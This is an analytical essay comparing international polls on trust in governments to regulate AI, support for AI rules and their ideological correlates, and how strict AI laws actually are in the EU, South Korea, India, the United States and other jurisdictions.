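In the 2025 survey, a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the EU to regulate AI, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China, but nine of those countries were EU members. In the nine middle-income countries, the medians were 50% for the United States, 42% for the EU and 39% for China. The 2026 comparison covers 12 of the survey's 37 countries and regions, according to *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026) from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. In the seven middle-income countries among those 12, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United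 States and 34% the EU, The News International reports. Those seven include Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, none of which was in the 2025 survey, so the change of countries could account for much of China's lead. Fagan also pointed to warmer views of China in many middle-income countries over the past year.

### Why 44% of Americans trusted their country and 31% their government

The American figures show most clearly that results depend on the question. Pew put trust at 44% and Ipsos at 31%. Pew interviewed its 3,605 Americans between 24 and 30 March 2025, and Ipsos did its fieldwork between 21 March and 4 April, so events in the news cannot explain the 13-point gap. Chance cannot explain it either. If Ipsos's American sample was about as large as its average country sample, some 770 people, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 2 points.

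Pew asked how much people trusted the United States to regulate the use of AI "effectively". The possible answers were a lot, some, not too much or none, and Pew counted the first two as trust. Ipsos asked about trust in the government to regulate AI "responsibly", in Stanford HAI's paraphrase.

These questions differ in at least three ways. People asked about "the United States" may think of Congress, the courts, the states and perhaps the country's engineers, while people asked about "the government" are more likely to think of the current administration. A government can also be effective without being responsible, for instance if it regulates AI competently in favour of its donors. And Pew counts "some trust" as trust, an answer that people with serious doubts can easily give. The samples differ too, since Pew recruits its American panel by drawing home addresses at random, while Ipsos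 relies mostly on people who have signed up for online surveys. No published comparison separates the effects of these differences, but the change from "country" to "government" probably matters a good deal.

The effect of the wording varies by country, so researchers can't correct for it by adding about 13 points to every score. The table compares the two surveys for 14 of the 21 countries that were in both, alongside the Pew figures on concern.

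| Country | Mainly concerned about AI (Pew) | Trust their country on AI (Pew) | Trust their government on AI (Ipsos) | Ipsos minus Pew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 39% | 33% | 61% | +28 |
| Mexico | 35% | 50% | 67% | +17 |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 50% | +13 |
| Brazil | 48% | 36% | 48% | +12 |
| Indonesia | 32% | 74% | 76% | +2 |
| Spain | 39% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Japan | 28% | 41% | 32% | −9 |
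| South Africa | 30% | 64% | 55% | −9 |
| United States | 50% | 44% | 31% | −13 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | 49% | −21 |
| Hungary | 33% | 56% | 33% | −23 |
| Canada | 45% | 64% | 40% | −24 |
| India | 19% | 89% | 65% | −24 |

Argentina has the second-lowest trust in Pew's survey but is well above average in Ipsos's. Across all 21 countries, the two measures correlate at only about 0.32, and at about zero without India and Indonesia. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether trusting countries pass stricter AI laws depending on which survey they use, even though both are respectable and were carried out in the same spring.

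### Online samples, fear and low knowledge

Part of the disagreement probably comes from who took part. Online surveys in poorer countries miss people without a good internet connection. Stanford HAI gives the example of a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, whose Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. Constant internet users are also more excited about AI, and excited people trust regulators more, so an online sample should raise measured trust in regulators. This could explain why Ipsos's scores are much higher than Pew's in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where Pew interviewed people face to face. But it doesn't explain why Pew's scores are higher than Ipsos's in India, South Africa and Turkey, where Pew also interviewed face to face.

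Where criticising the government is risky, people may say they trust it when they don't, and interviewing them in person at home can make this more likely. China is the obvious concern, but neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the Ipsos results on regulatory trust include a figure for it. The concern also applies, to a lesser degree, to Singapore's 81%, because one party has governed the country since before independence. The score may be sincere, since Singaporeans have good reasons to think their state competent, but a survey question cannot distinguish sincere trust from prudence.

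Many respondents also know very little about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 14% of people in the median country had heard nothing at all about it, as had 49% in Kenya. In India, 46% had heard at least a little, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it. So at least 43% of Indian adults trusted India to regulate something they did not report having heard of, and their answers can only be about India or its government.

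Survey answers in India might change quickly as people learn more about AI. Ipsos found that nervousness about AI in India rose 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country.

### Support for regulation in general

Hampson and colleagues found that a clear majority of people across the 16 countries they studied agreed that governments should regulate the development and use of AI. Support was strongest in Africa and the Middle East, the regions that were also most positive about AI. Three-quarters of people there trusted AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. To explain this, the researchers argue that people embrace a technology when they believe good governance will hold it to account. Ipsos found 79% support for making companies disclose their use of AI, and this view was common in all 30 countries it surveyed.

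Agreement bias is another possible explanation. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, and their share varies between countries. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people with a real opinion want regulation, but 10% of respondents in the first and 40% in the second agree with any statement. A poll will then show 55% support in the first (10% plus half of the remaining 90%) and 70% in the second (40% plus half of the remaining 60%). The same habit would raise agreement that AI is trustworthy, so it could produce the combination of support for regulation and trust in AI that Hampson and colleagues found in Africa and the Middle East. Their explanation may still be right, but agree-or-disagree questions can't show which of the two is correct.

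A forced choice avoids this problem because there is no statement to agree with. In a survey published in 2026, Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries whether it mattered more to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to use regulation to protect industries that AI may affect. Innovation was chosen by 58% and regulation by 41%. A majority chose regulation only in India (54%), South Africa (53%) and Ireland (52%). The share choosing regulation was lowest in Nigeria (29%) and South Korea (30%), and it was 44% in the United States.

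Google's survey doesn't establish that the public turns against AI rules once they involve trade-offs. Google sells AI, and the option its survey offered was protection for existing industries, which sounds more like shielding taxi firms from robotaxis than testing a model for dangerous abilities. Someone who wants both strict safety rules and new medicines could easily have chosen innovation. Still, regulation had a clear majority in one survey and only a minority in most countries in the other, which shows how much the consensus depends on a question with only one attractive answer.

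In 2025 the Civic Health and Institutions Project, a team of academic pollsters, asked people in all 50 US states whether federal AI regulation would go too far or not far enough, with "not sure" as a third option. Nationally, 41% said not far enough and 27% said too far, and the first group was larger in every state. About a third were unsure. Without that option, they would have had to pick a side or skip the question. The 41% is a relative preference, since respondents were judging regulation against what they expected from the government.

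### Particular rules

Pew's reports on its 2025 and 2026 surveys cover awareness, concern, expected effects and trust. The most concrete measure in the Ipsos results that Stanford HAI compiles is a duty to disclose AI use. This is close to labelling, the second of the six rungs on the ladder of stringency, and it costs companies little and users nothing. Labels were also popular in health polls. Large majorities support disclosure in 30 countries, which is good evidence that governments could require it almost anywhere.

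Comparable evidence on stricter measures, such as licensing, a pause in development or a ban, is scarce. Polls on these measures mostly cover one country at a time. Academic studies of support for AI rules, such as a seven-country experiment and an 11-country survey, do not replace a regular international poll on them. The few trade-off questions that pollsters have asked in several countries, like the one from Google and Ipsos, concern innovation and jobs more than safety.

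Respondents also mean different things by "AI". Hampson and colleagues found that 51% had confidence in narrow AI, such as translation tools, voice assistants and spam filters, and that confidence fell when people heard terms like "superintelligence". Someone who wants little AI regulation because they are thinking of a spam filter might well support a strict rule on a frontier model. To find out, pollsters would need to describe the system as well as the measure and its drawbacks, such as a year's delay before new models reach the public. They could also offer a range of measures, from a label to a ban, so that respondents could show how much regulation they want.

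## Do attitudes to the state explain support for AI rules?

The international polls mostly don't show whether people who want a bigger role for the state also want AI regulated. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, checked this directly. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults through the online panels of the survey firm Dynata, with about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

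Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28, and every country's average was above the midpoint of 4. They were also asked whether incomes should be more equal or depend more on individual effort, whether businesses should be publicly or privately owned, and whether governments should provide for everyone or people should provide for themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg averaged these three answers into an index of left-right ideology. But the last two questions are close to the World Values Survey scales that Pitlik and Kouba used to measure support for state intervention, so the index mostly measures what people think the state should do. This makes the study about as direct a test of the popular explanation as anyone has run on individuals.

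### Choosing between packages of rules

Most of the survey was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in their purpose (protecting people's safety or promoting innovation), who wrote them (government authorities or technology firms) and where they applied (nationally or internationally). Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and then rated both.

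A computer assigns the features at random, so safety proposals are no more likely than innovation proposals to come with government control. If people pick safety proposals more often, the safety feature must be the reason. Respondents also have to reject something, so people who tend to agree with every statement cannot inflate the result.

The main statistic is the marginal mean, which is the share of proposals with a given feature that people chose, whatever the other features were. Suppose there are only two features and four pairs:

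| Pair | Proposal A | Proposal B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safety, government | innovation, firms | A |
| 2 | safety, firms | innovation, government | A |
| 3 | innovation, government | safety, firms | A |
| 4 | safety, government | safety, firms | A |

Five of the eight proposals are about safety, and people chose three of them, so the marginal mean for safety is 3/5, or 0.60. They chose one of the three innovation proposals, which gives 0.33. The marginal mean is 3/4 for government and 1/4 for firms. A value of 0.5 means a feature makes no difference.

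Pair 4 doesn't help compare safety with innovation, because a safety proposal wins whichever one people choose. Pairs like this pull the marginal means toward 0.5. In the real experiment, both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs.

Across the seven countries, the marginal mean was about 0.56 for safety and 0.44 for innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. When the two proposals had different purposes, people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each, or 53% to 47% when the proposals differed. For comparison, people chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time. Random assignment stops this habit from biasing the results, but it shows how lightly many respondents held their views about who should write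 the rules.

The purpose of the rules mattered about equally in all three areas. Who wrote them mattered for policing and warfare but not for the workplace, where people had no clear preference between governments and firms. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points.

The countries differed considerably. The last three columns give the gap between the two marginal means in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the alternative.

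| Country | AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1 | +10 | −4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| United States | 5.40 | +17 | +3 | 0 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14 | −3 | +7 |
| India | 4.77 | +3 | +2 | +5 |

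Chinese respondents agreed most that AI requires regulation and had the strongest preference for government control, but their slight preference for safety over innovation could be due to chance. Many of them presumably see regulation as a way for the state to direct AI development as well as restrain it. The first column alone makes Chinese and British attitudes look more alike than they are.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on growth, and that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to rules written by firms because their states are less well equipped to regulate complex technology. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. In Brazil and South Africa the preference for firms appeared only in the workplace questions, and in South Africa the overall preference for firms was too small to distinguish from chance.

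The Indian figures need the most caution. Only about 5% of the Indian sample, or 107 people, had little schooling, so Dynata weighted their answers more heavily, in some cases by a factor of more than 17, to match the population. Judging by how widely the weights vary, they probably account for about half of the Indian averages. In the unweighted data, Indian respondents had a statistically clear preference for safety and for government control. More than half of them also failed an attention check, compared with 39% of the whole sample, though dropping everyone who failed it hardly changed the overall results.

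Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 elite respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. So the group with more confidence in government control was also less worried about safety. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

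### Views of the state and general support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg used a regression to estimate how strongly each characteristic of respondents is related to agreement that AI requires regulation, holding the others constant. On the 7-point scale, people who favoured a larger state scored 0.09 points higher than people in the centre, and people who favoured a smaller one scored 0.04 points lower. The 0.13-point difference between the two groups is too small to distinguish from chance. Trust in the national government made no clear difference either, with high-trust people scoring 0.12 points above low-trust people.

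Other characteristics mattered several times as much. People who thought AI was more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher than people who thought the opposite. The differences between people with high and low education, with high and low incomes, and aged over 65 and under 35 were about as large.

The difference in support for regulation between people who favour a large state and people who favour a small one is too small to distinguish from chance. Given the large sample and its standard errors, the true difference could be up to roughly 0.3 points, about half the difference that perceived risk makes. So views of the state may have some effect on support for regulation within these countries, but a strong one is unlikely.

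Perceived risk is a weaker predictor of support for regulation than it first appears. The simple correlation between the two was only 0.11, and the whole regression accounts for about 15% of the variation in support. Support also does not rise steadily with worry, since people in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation 0.21 points less than people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. Perhaps people with no strong opinion about AI pick the middle of every scale, in which case part of the apparent effect of risk is really an effect of caring about the subject.

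The regression could also hide an effect of attitudes to the state, though the simple correlations, which hold nothing constant, do not suggest much of one. Support for regulation had a correlation of 0.02 with views of the state and 0.06 with trust in government. An effect could be hidden if people who favour a large state distrust companies, see AI as riskier because companies make it, and want it regulated for that reason. The regression would miss this effect because it holds perceived risk and trust in technology firms constant.

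A more serious limitation is that the question doesn't measure how strict people want regulation to be. Someone who wants AI companies to label deepfakes and someone who wants a criminal ban on superintelligence can both strongly agree that AI requires regulation. The experiment did not vary penalties or strictness either, so a proposal from "government authorities" could involve anything from a guideline to a prison sentence. The study therefore gives good evidence that people on both sides of the argument about the state accept some regulation of AI, but almost none about how much compulsion either side would accept.

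Attitudes to the state did seem to affect whom people wanted in charge. In the experiment, the preference for government authorities over technology firms was stronger among respondents who trusted their government and weaker among those who trusted technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that left-leaning people would also prefer government control more strongly, but found only a modest difference. The comparisons by trust were exploratory. If they hold up, a distrustful public might want AI rules as much as a trusting one but object more when its own government writes them.

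### Support for stricter rules

Attitudes to the state ought to matter more when a question is about how strict the rules should be. The SCOaPP-11 survey (Societal Challenges, Public Opinion and Public Policies) offers some evidence that they do. It covered 24,493 people in the United States, South Korea, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that left-leaning respondents wanted stricter rules on AI in the workplace than right-leaning ones did.

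AI's effect on jobs mattered more than ideology. The researchers gave respondents different scenarios for how AI would affect employment. Demand for strict rules was highest when firms cut jobs without making any extra profit, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left and the right both reacted this way, and radical-right voters were as sensitive to job effects as anyone. The peak in demand when profits didn't rise is a little surprising, because if resentment of rich companies drove the answers, job cuts that made shareholders richer should have provoked more. People seem to accept job losses more readily when the economy gains something from them.

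Sacchi and Buzzelli date the interviews to spring 2024 in one place and to "between 2024 and 2025" in another. Most of the interviews almost certainly took place in spring 2024, because two of the researchers presented preliminary results from ten countries at a conference in Reykjavik on 22–24 May 2024, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Grand challenges and public opinion*. Interviews in the eleventh country probably came later, which would explain the second date. Either way, respondents answered at least several months before Lundgren and Tallberg's did, and well before the public argument about frontier AI in September 2026.

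In both studies, large majorities across very different countries want AI regulated. In SCOaPP-11, support for an independent authority to monitor generative AI ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. The studies differ only on whether ideology matters, most likely because their surveys used different questions. A conservative and a socialist can easily agree on whether AI needs regulation at all, but how strictly the state should control an employer who replaces workers with software is part of an old left-right dispute about business and labour.

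The choice of countries may matter too. All the SCOaPP-11 countries are democracies with long-running competition between left and right, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg combined Germany and Britain with China, India, Brazil and South Africa. If views of the state affected support for AI rules in only some of their seven countries, or in opposite directions, the average effect could be near zero. The measures of ideology may also differ. Lundgren and Tallberg's index comes from three questions about the economy, while a respondent's party or self-description as left or right also reflects loyalties and views on subjects such as immigration. Timing is a weaker explanation, since there is little sign that AI became less partisan between 2024 and 2025.

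Some independent evidence supports the view that AI in general does not yet divide left from right. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue, even though new technologies have often caused political conflict and many people expect AI to transform the labour market.

Other experiments test whether job losses raise support for AI rules. *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* reports one in which people read news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work. The researchers expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially when it was about the reader's own type of job, but found only modest effects on average. This is compatible with SCOaPP-11 because the experiments differ. In the news experiment,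 people read about something that might happen, which many of them will have heard before. The SCOaPP-11 scenarios fix what the AI does to jobs and profits before people decide how strict the rules should be. General worry about jobs may do little to change opinions about regulation, even if people judge particular cases very differently.

Two American studies come closer to linking general attitudes with particular rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a nationally representative survey from 2023 to examine support for softer measures, such as slowing AI development, and stronger ones, such as banning advanced AI. Support for both was higher among people who trusted the government more or thought AI was risky, and lower among people who trusted AI companies or AI itself.

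The findings on companies fit Pitlik and Kouba's result that support for intervention depends partly on whether people trust the state or big business more. The finding on government seems to conflict with Lundgren and Tallberg, who found that trust in government made no clear difference to support for regulation. Strictness may also explain this. People can agree that AI requires regulation without giving power to anyone in particular, so trust in government plausibly matters more for a ban, whose supporters must trust the authorities to decide what to prohibit and to enforce the prohibition sensibly.

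The link that Bullock and colleagues found could also partly reflect which party held the presidency. Americans tend to trust the government more when the president is from their own party. In 2023 the president was a Democrat, so the people who trusted the government were disproportionately Democrats, who on average are more supportive of regulation. By December 2025 the president was a Republican, and the people who trusted the government would have been a rather different group. Repeating the survey under a Republican president would help to test this explanation.

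*What governs attitudes towards AI*, the other American study, measured values in surveys of 3,524 adults and 425 technology workers studying for an online master's degree in computer science. The researchers found that individualism and egalitarianism were important drivers of attitudes to AI, along with general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. In this kind of research, individualism usually means a belief that the government should leave people alone, which is close to the attitude in the popular explanation. Expecting benefits from AI made people more favourable to its use but did not affect their views on governing it. This goes against the idea that enthusiasts oppose regulation because they have more to lose from it.

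In the United States, attitudes to the state seem to influence opinions about AI rules. This is the country where one would most expect that, because its politics has centred on arguments over the size of government for decades. The same may not be true of Japan or Denmark.

Political campaigns could also make attitudes to the state matter more than they do now. In 2024, Gallego and Kuo's *Preferences over AI Regulation* tested how arguments about the risks of AI, the costs of regulation and the alternatives to government regulation affected support for AI rules in large samples from China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each type of argument could change support in most of the countries, on subjects from data privacy to discrimination. Arguments about costs lowered support the most in most policy areas.

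Most polls on AI regulation don't mention costs, and the public has heard little organised argument against particular rules. If companies and politicians start making that argument, people who already dislike government intervention will probably be the most easily convinced. Ideology could then predict support for AI rules much better than it did in December 2025. Gallego and Kuo's result suggests that the current agreement between left and right is not very firm, but it doesn't show that ideology will become a stronger predictor.

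### Comparing people within a country and comparing countries

Even if Lundgren and Tallberg's result on ideology is right, it does not show that national attitudes to the state are irrelevant. Their regression includes country fixed effects, so it compares Germans with other Germans and Indians with other Indians. It cannot show whether different views of the state lead Germans as a whole to want more regulation than Indians.

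Suppose a quarter of people in country A favour a large state, and three-quarters do in country B. Everybody in A gives AI regulation a score of 4.5, whatever they think of the state, and everybody in B gives it 5.5. The regression estimate for attitudes to the state is therefore zero, and the whole 1-point difference is absorbed by the two country baselines, even though the country with more support for a large state wants AI regulated more. This could easily happen in practice. For example, a long history of state intervention in B might have led its newspapers, schools and political parties to treat regulation as normal, so that even people who would like a smaller state expect new technology to come with rules.

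Within countries, people who see more risk in AI are more likely to want it regulated, but this pattern can reverse between countries. Of the seven populations Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, the Chinese were the most optimistic about AI and also the most likely to agree that it requires regulation.

Differences between countries account for only about 3% of the variation in support for AI regulation. The seven national averages range from 4.77 to 5.59. The rest of the variation is among people in the same country. But a small difference between averages can matter politically if it moves support for a proposal from just under half of voters to just over half.

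Seven averages are too few to settle whether national attitudes matter. With so few countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and many other differences between China and Britain could also produce a correlation.

*Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares average attitudes to AI in 47 countries, taken from a University of Melbourne online survey, with each country's score on a democracy index from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries were less accepting of AI, trusted it less and thought it less trustworthy. Democracy scores alone accounted for 47% to 60% of the variation between countries on these three measures.

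Much of the link between democracy and attitudes to AI reflects other differences between countries. A country with a democracy score five points higher rated AI about 0.9 points less trustworthy on a 7-point scale, but the difference fell to about 0.3 points after Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for income, age, sex, education and knowledge of AI. With these controls, the link with trust in AI was no longer statistically significant, but the links with acceptance and trustworthiness were. Those two links also remained when the researchers left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, or used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. The full model has eleven explanatory variables for only 47 countries, so the exact size of the remaining association is uncertain. Kiss and Rosa-García caution that these are correlations, not causal effects.

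Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions from the authorities may mind opaque decisions from machines less. If so, a population that readily accepts orders from the state might also accept AI more readily and press less for rules to restrain it, nearly the opposite of the popular explanation. But Kiss and Rosa-García did not measure deference to authority, and a democracy score describes a country's institutions, not what its people think of state intervention. People in undemocratic countries may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes.

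People can also accept AI without opposing rules on it, as the answers from China show and as Hampson and colleagues found in Africa and the Middle East. So a country's enthusiasm for AI is a poor guide to how strict a law its people would accept.

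## Do countries that accept more compulsion have stricter AI rules?

If attitudes to the state shape AI law, countries whose people accept more compulsion should have stricter rules. Testing this requires a measure of how strict each country's rules are, which is harder to find than polls of public attitudes because governments publish a great deal about AI that is not binding.

### How strict each country's rules are

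The most careful attempt is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the original texts of laws, guidance, strategies and bills in twenty jurisdictions, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. A document qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or one of its types, such as generative AI, or if it dealt with a risk specific to these models, such as loss of human control. In the 101 documents that qualified, they found 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting. They also recorded every case where a full search found nothing, so readers can distinguish those cases from incomplete searches.

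They coded the legal status of each document separately from the force of its wording, because the two often differ. The AI Act's duty to test models with systemic risk is mandatory in wording and binding in law. Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI uses mandatory wording but creates no duty that a court would enforce. A guidance note from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates is soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues class such recommendations as enforceable soft law if the body that issued them has enforcement powers.

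Only 85 of the 382 provisions are in binding law that is already in force. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea 8. Taiwan, Australia, Singapore, Peru, Canada, Dubai's financial free zone and India share the other 21, and India has just one. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none.

These counts are a poor guide to stringency. All twelve British provisions come from two statutes, on online safety and on crime, and none puts a duty on developers of general-purpose models. Brazil's eighteen cover matters such as synthetic material in election campaigns and the courts' own use of AI, while its general AI bill has spent more than three years in the legislature. Schwab and colleagues warn that a count shows where there are many rules, which may not be where the rules are strong. They built their categories partly from the AI Act, which partly explains the EU's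 complete coverage.

Only two of the twenty jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, have put binding duties on companies that build general-purpose models. The mapping is inconsistent about whether South Korea also requires model evaluations. Its abstract lists the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding duty to evaluate models, but its detailed findings also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The article's wording probably explains the discrepancy, since it only requires companies offering high-impact AI to make an effort to get certified beforehand.

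The sample leaves out the United States and China. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but CERRE notes that several states have passed AI laws, most notably California and New York. China regulates companies that offer generative AI to the public. Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI laws.

### Ranking ten jurisdictions

This illustrative comparison uses the ten jurisdictions below because they have comparable polling and range from strict AI rules to none.

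Regulatory trust is the share of people in the 2025 survey by Poushter and colleagues who trust their own country to regulate AI effectively. For the EU, it is the share who trust the EU to do so, a median of 54% across nine member countries (Pew Research Center, *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 2025).

Jurisdictions that bind AI developers rank as the strictest. The EU is ahead of South Korea because its fines are far larger and its duties start at a tenth of the computing power that triggers South Korea's. The United States is third because only some states have acted. Jurisdictions whose binding rules on general-purpose AI apply only to others, such as platforms and courts, rank next, in order of how many binding provisions Schwab and colleagues found. Japan and Israel have no binding rules on general-purpose AI and tie for last.

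| Jurisdiction | Binding rules apply to | Trust | Trust rank | Stringency rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | developers | 54% | 7 | 1 | 36 |
| South Korea | developers | 55% | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| United States | developers, in some states | 44% | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| Brazil | others only | 36% | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | others only | 57% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Australia | others only | 65% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
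| Canada | others only | 64% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| India | others only | 89% | 1 | 8 | 49 |
| Japan | nobody | 41% | 9 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| Israel | nobody | 72% | 2 | 9.5 | 56.25 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how far two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. With d as the difference between a jurisdiction's two ranks and n as the number of jurisdictions, the formula is:

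ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

India is 1st for trust and 8th for stringency, so d is −7 and d² is 49. The ten squared differences add up to 236.5, which gives:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 236.5) / (10 × 99) ≈ −0.43

The formula is exact only when there are no ties. Correcting for the tie between Japan and Israel changes the result to −0.44, and the figures below include the same correction.

Jurisdictions with more trusting publics tend to have weaker AI rules, the opposite of what the popular explanation predicts. If anything, this resembles Aghion and colleagues' finding that distrustful countries regulate more, although they measured trust in other people.

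But regulatory trust is a poor measure of tolerance for compulsion. Gelfand and colleagues' cultural tightness scores are more general and cover eight of the ten countries: India (11.0), South Korea (10.0), Japan (8.6), the United Kingdom (6.9), the United States (5.1), Australia (4.4), Brazil (3.5) and Israel (3.1). Pitlik and Kouba's index of support for state intervention comes closer to the popular idea, although it dates from the 2000s. Its correlation with stringency uses the scores given earlier for South Korea, Australia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The next table gives the correlations for these measures and for some variations on the first one.

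| Measure of attitudes | Cases | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Pew trust, as above | 10 | −0.44 |
| Pew trust, adding Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | 13 | −0.20 |
| Pew trust, counting nine EU members separately | 18 | −0.29 |
| Pew trust, seven countries with Ipsos scores in the earlier table | 7 | −0.25 |
| Ipsos trust, same seven countries | 7 | −0.04 |
| Cultural tightness | 8 | 0.13 |
| Cultural tightness, without South Korea | 7 | −0.13 |
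| Support for state intervention | 5 | 0.15 |

None of these correlations is distinguishable from zero, which with ten cases would take a correlation of about 0.65 in either direction. Unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong as −0.44 about one time in five. Adding three African countries with no binding rules halves the correlation, and leaving out South Korea reverses the sign for tightness. Researchers would need around 85 independent countries for a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and around 30 for one of 0.5. The world has nowhere near 85 independent AI laws, so a larger sample won't solve this problem for some years. The results do more or less rule out a positive relationship between trust and stringency strong enough to predict a country's AI law from a poll.

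### India, Greece and the United States

India and Israel account for nearly half of the sum of squared differences. In India, 71% of adults had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI, and the next highest figure among the 25 countries was Israel's 39%. Yet India's one binding provision applies to online platforms. A platform must report certain material if another law already makes reporting the offence compulsory, and one that fails to act loses its protection from liability for what users post. India has also decided against penalties where it could have proposed them. Its 2025 guidelines plan a national database where AI incidents can be reported without threat of punishment, and Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that had deliberately omitted a penalty.

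The Indian government could probably adopt strict AI rules without much public resistance. It has not done so, because the public's willingness to accept such rules does not pressure the government to adopt them. Trust might still matter a great deal if the government decided to adopt strict rules, but comparing existing laws cannot show this.

Greece's AI rules are poor evidence that public distrust leads to stricter regulation, because Greece has little influence over EU law. Greeks trust their country to regulate AI less than any other public in Pew's survey, while 70% of Germans trust theirs, yet the EU AI Act applies equally in both countries. Greece has about 2% of the EU's population and one vote among 27 in the Council, where most EU laws need the support of 15 states representing 65% of the population. The Act would almost certainly be the same if every Greek trusted the state completely.

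For this reason EU members don't count as independent cases. Counting each of the nine that Pew surveyed as a separate case raises the total from 10 to 18 and makes the evidence look stronger, but all nine share one decision. National governments do differ in how they enforce the Act, so Greek attitudes could affect enforcement in Greece. Countries outside the EU may not be independent cases either. Switzerland has no binding rules on general-purpose AI, and an expert who reviewed the Swiss findings for Schwab and colleagues attributed this to reliance on the AI Act's reach into other countries. Swiss law is therefore partly a response to EU law, regardless of Swiss attitudes toward the state.

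In the United States, the answer depends on which government one considers. Americans have less trust in their country to regulate AI than most people have in theirs. In a 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI and 59% did not trust companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). As the popular explanation would predict, the federal government has not imposed a comprehensive law. But California has imposed binding rules on the world's largest developers and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Pew's question about trust in "the United States" does not measure trust in California's government.

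Federal AI safety rules in the US are weak, but the government still intervenes in the industry. CERRE, whose report had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, argues that since the 2025 AI Action Plan the Trump administration has asserted influence over the whole AI industry in order to beat China. In CERRE's view, this has brought federal policy closer to the Chinese model. A government can therefore be quite interventionist without requiring developers to test their models, so ranking countries by state control of AI gives a different order from ranking them by safety rules.

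### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one AI law and passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. The Assembly had impeached the president less than two weeks earlier, so the near-unanimous vote suggests that the parties disagreed little about the law. Its full title, the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of a Trust Foundation, mentions development before trust, and the law includes a good deal of support for the industry as well as the duties it imposes. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

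In South Korea, companies must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or high-impact AI, which includes uses in health care, hiring and lending. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life and report the results to the science ministry. A decree limits these safety duties to systems that used at least 10^26 operations of training compute, are state of the art, and pose a sufficiently severe risk. In the EU, crossing a lower compute threshold is enough by itself to trigger safety duties, although the company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

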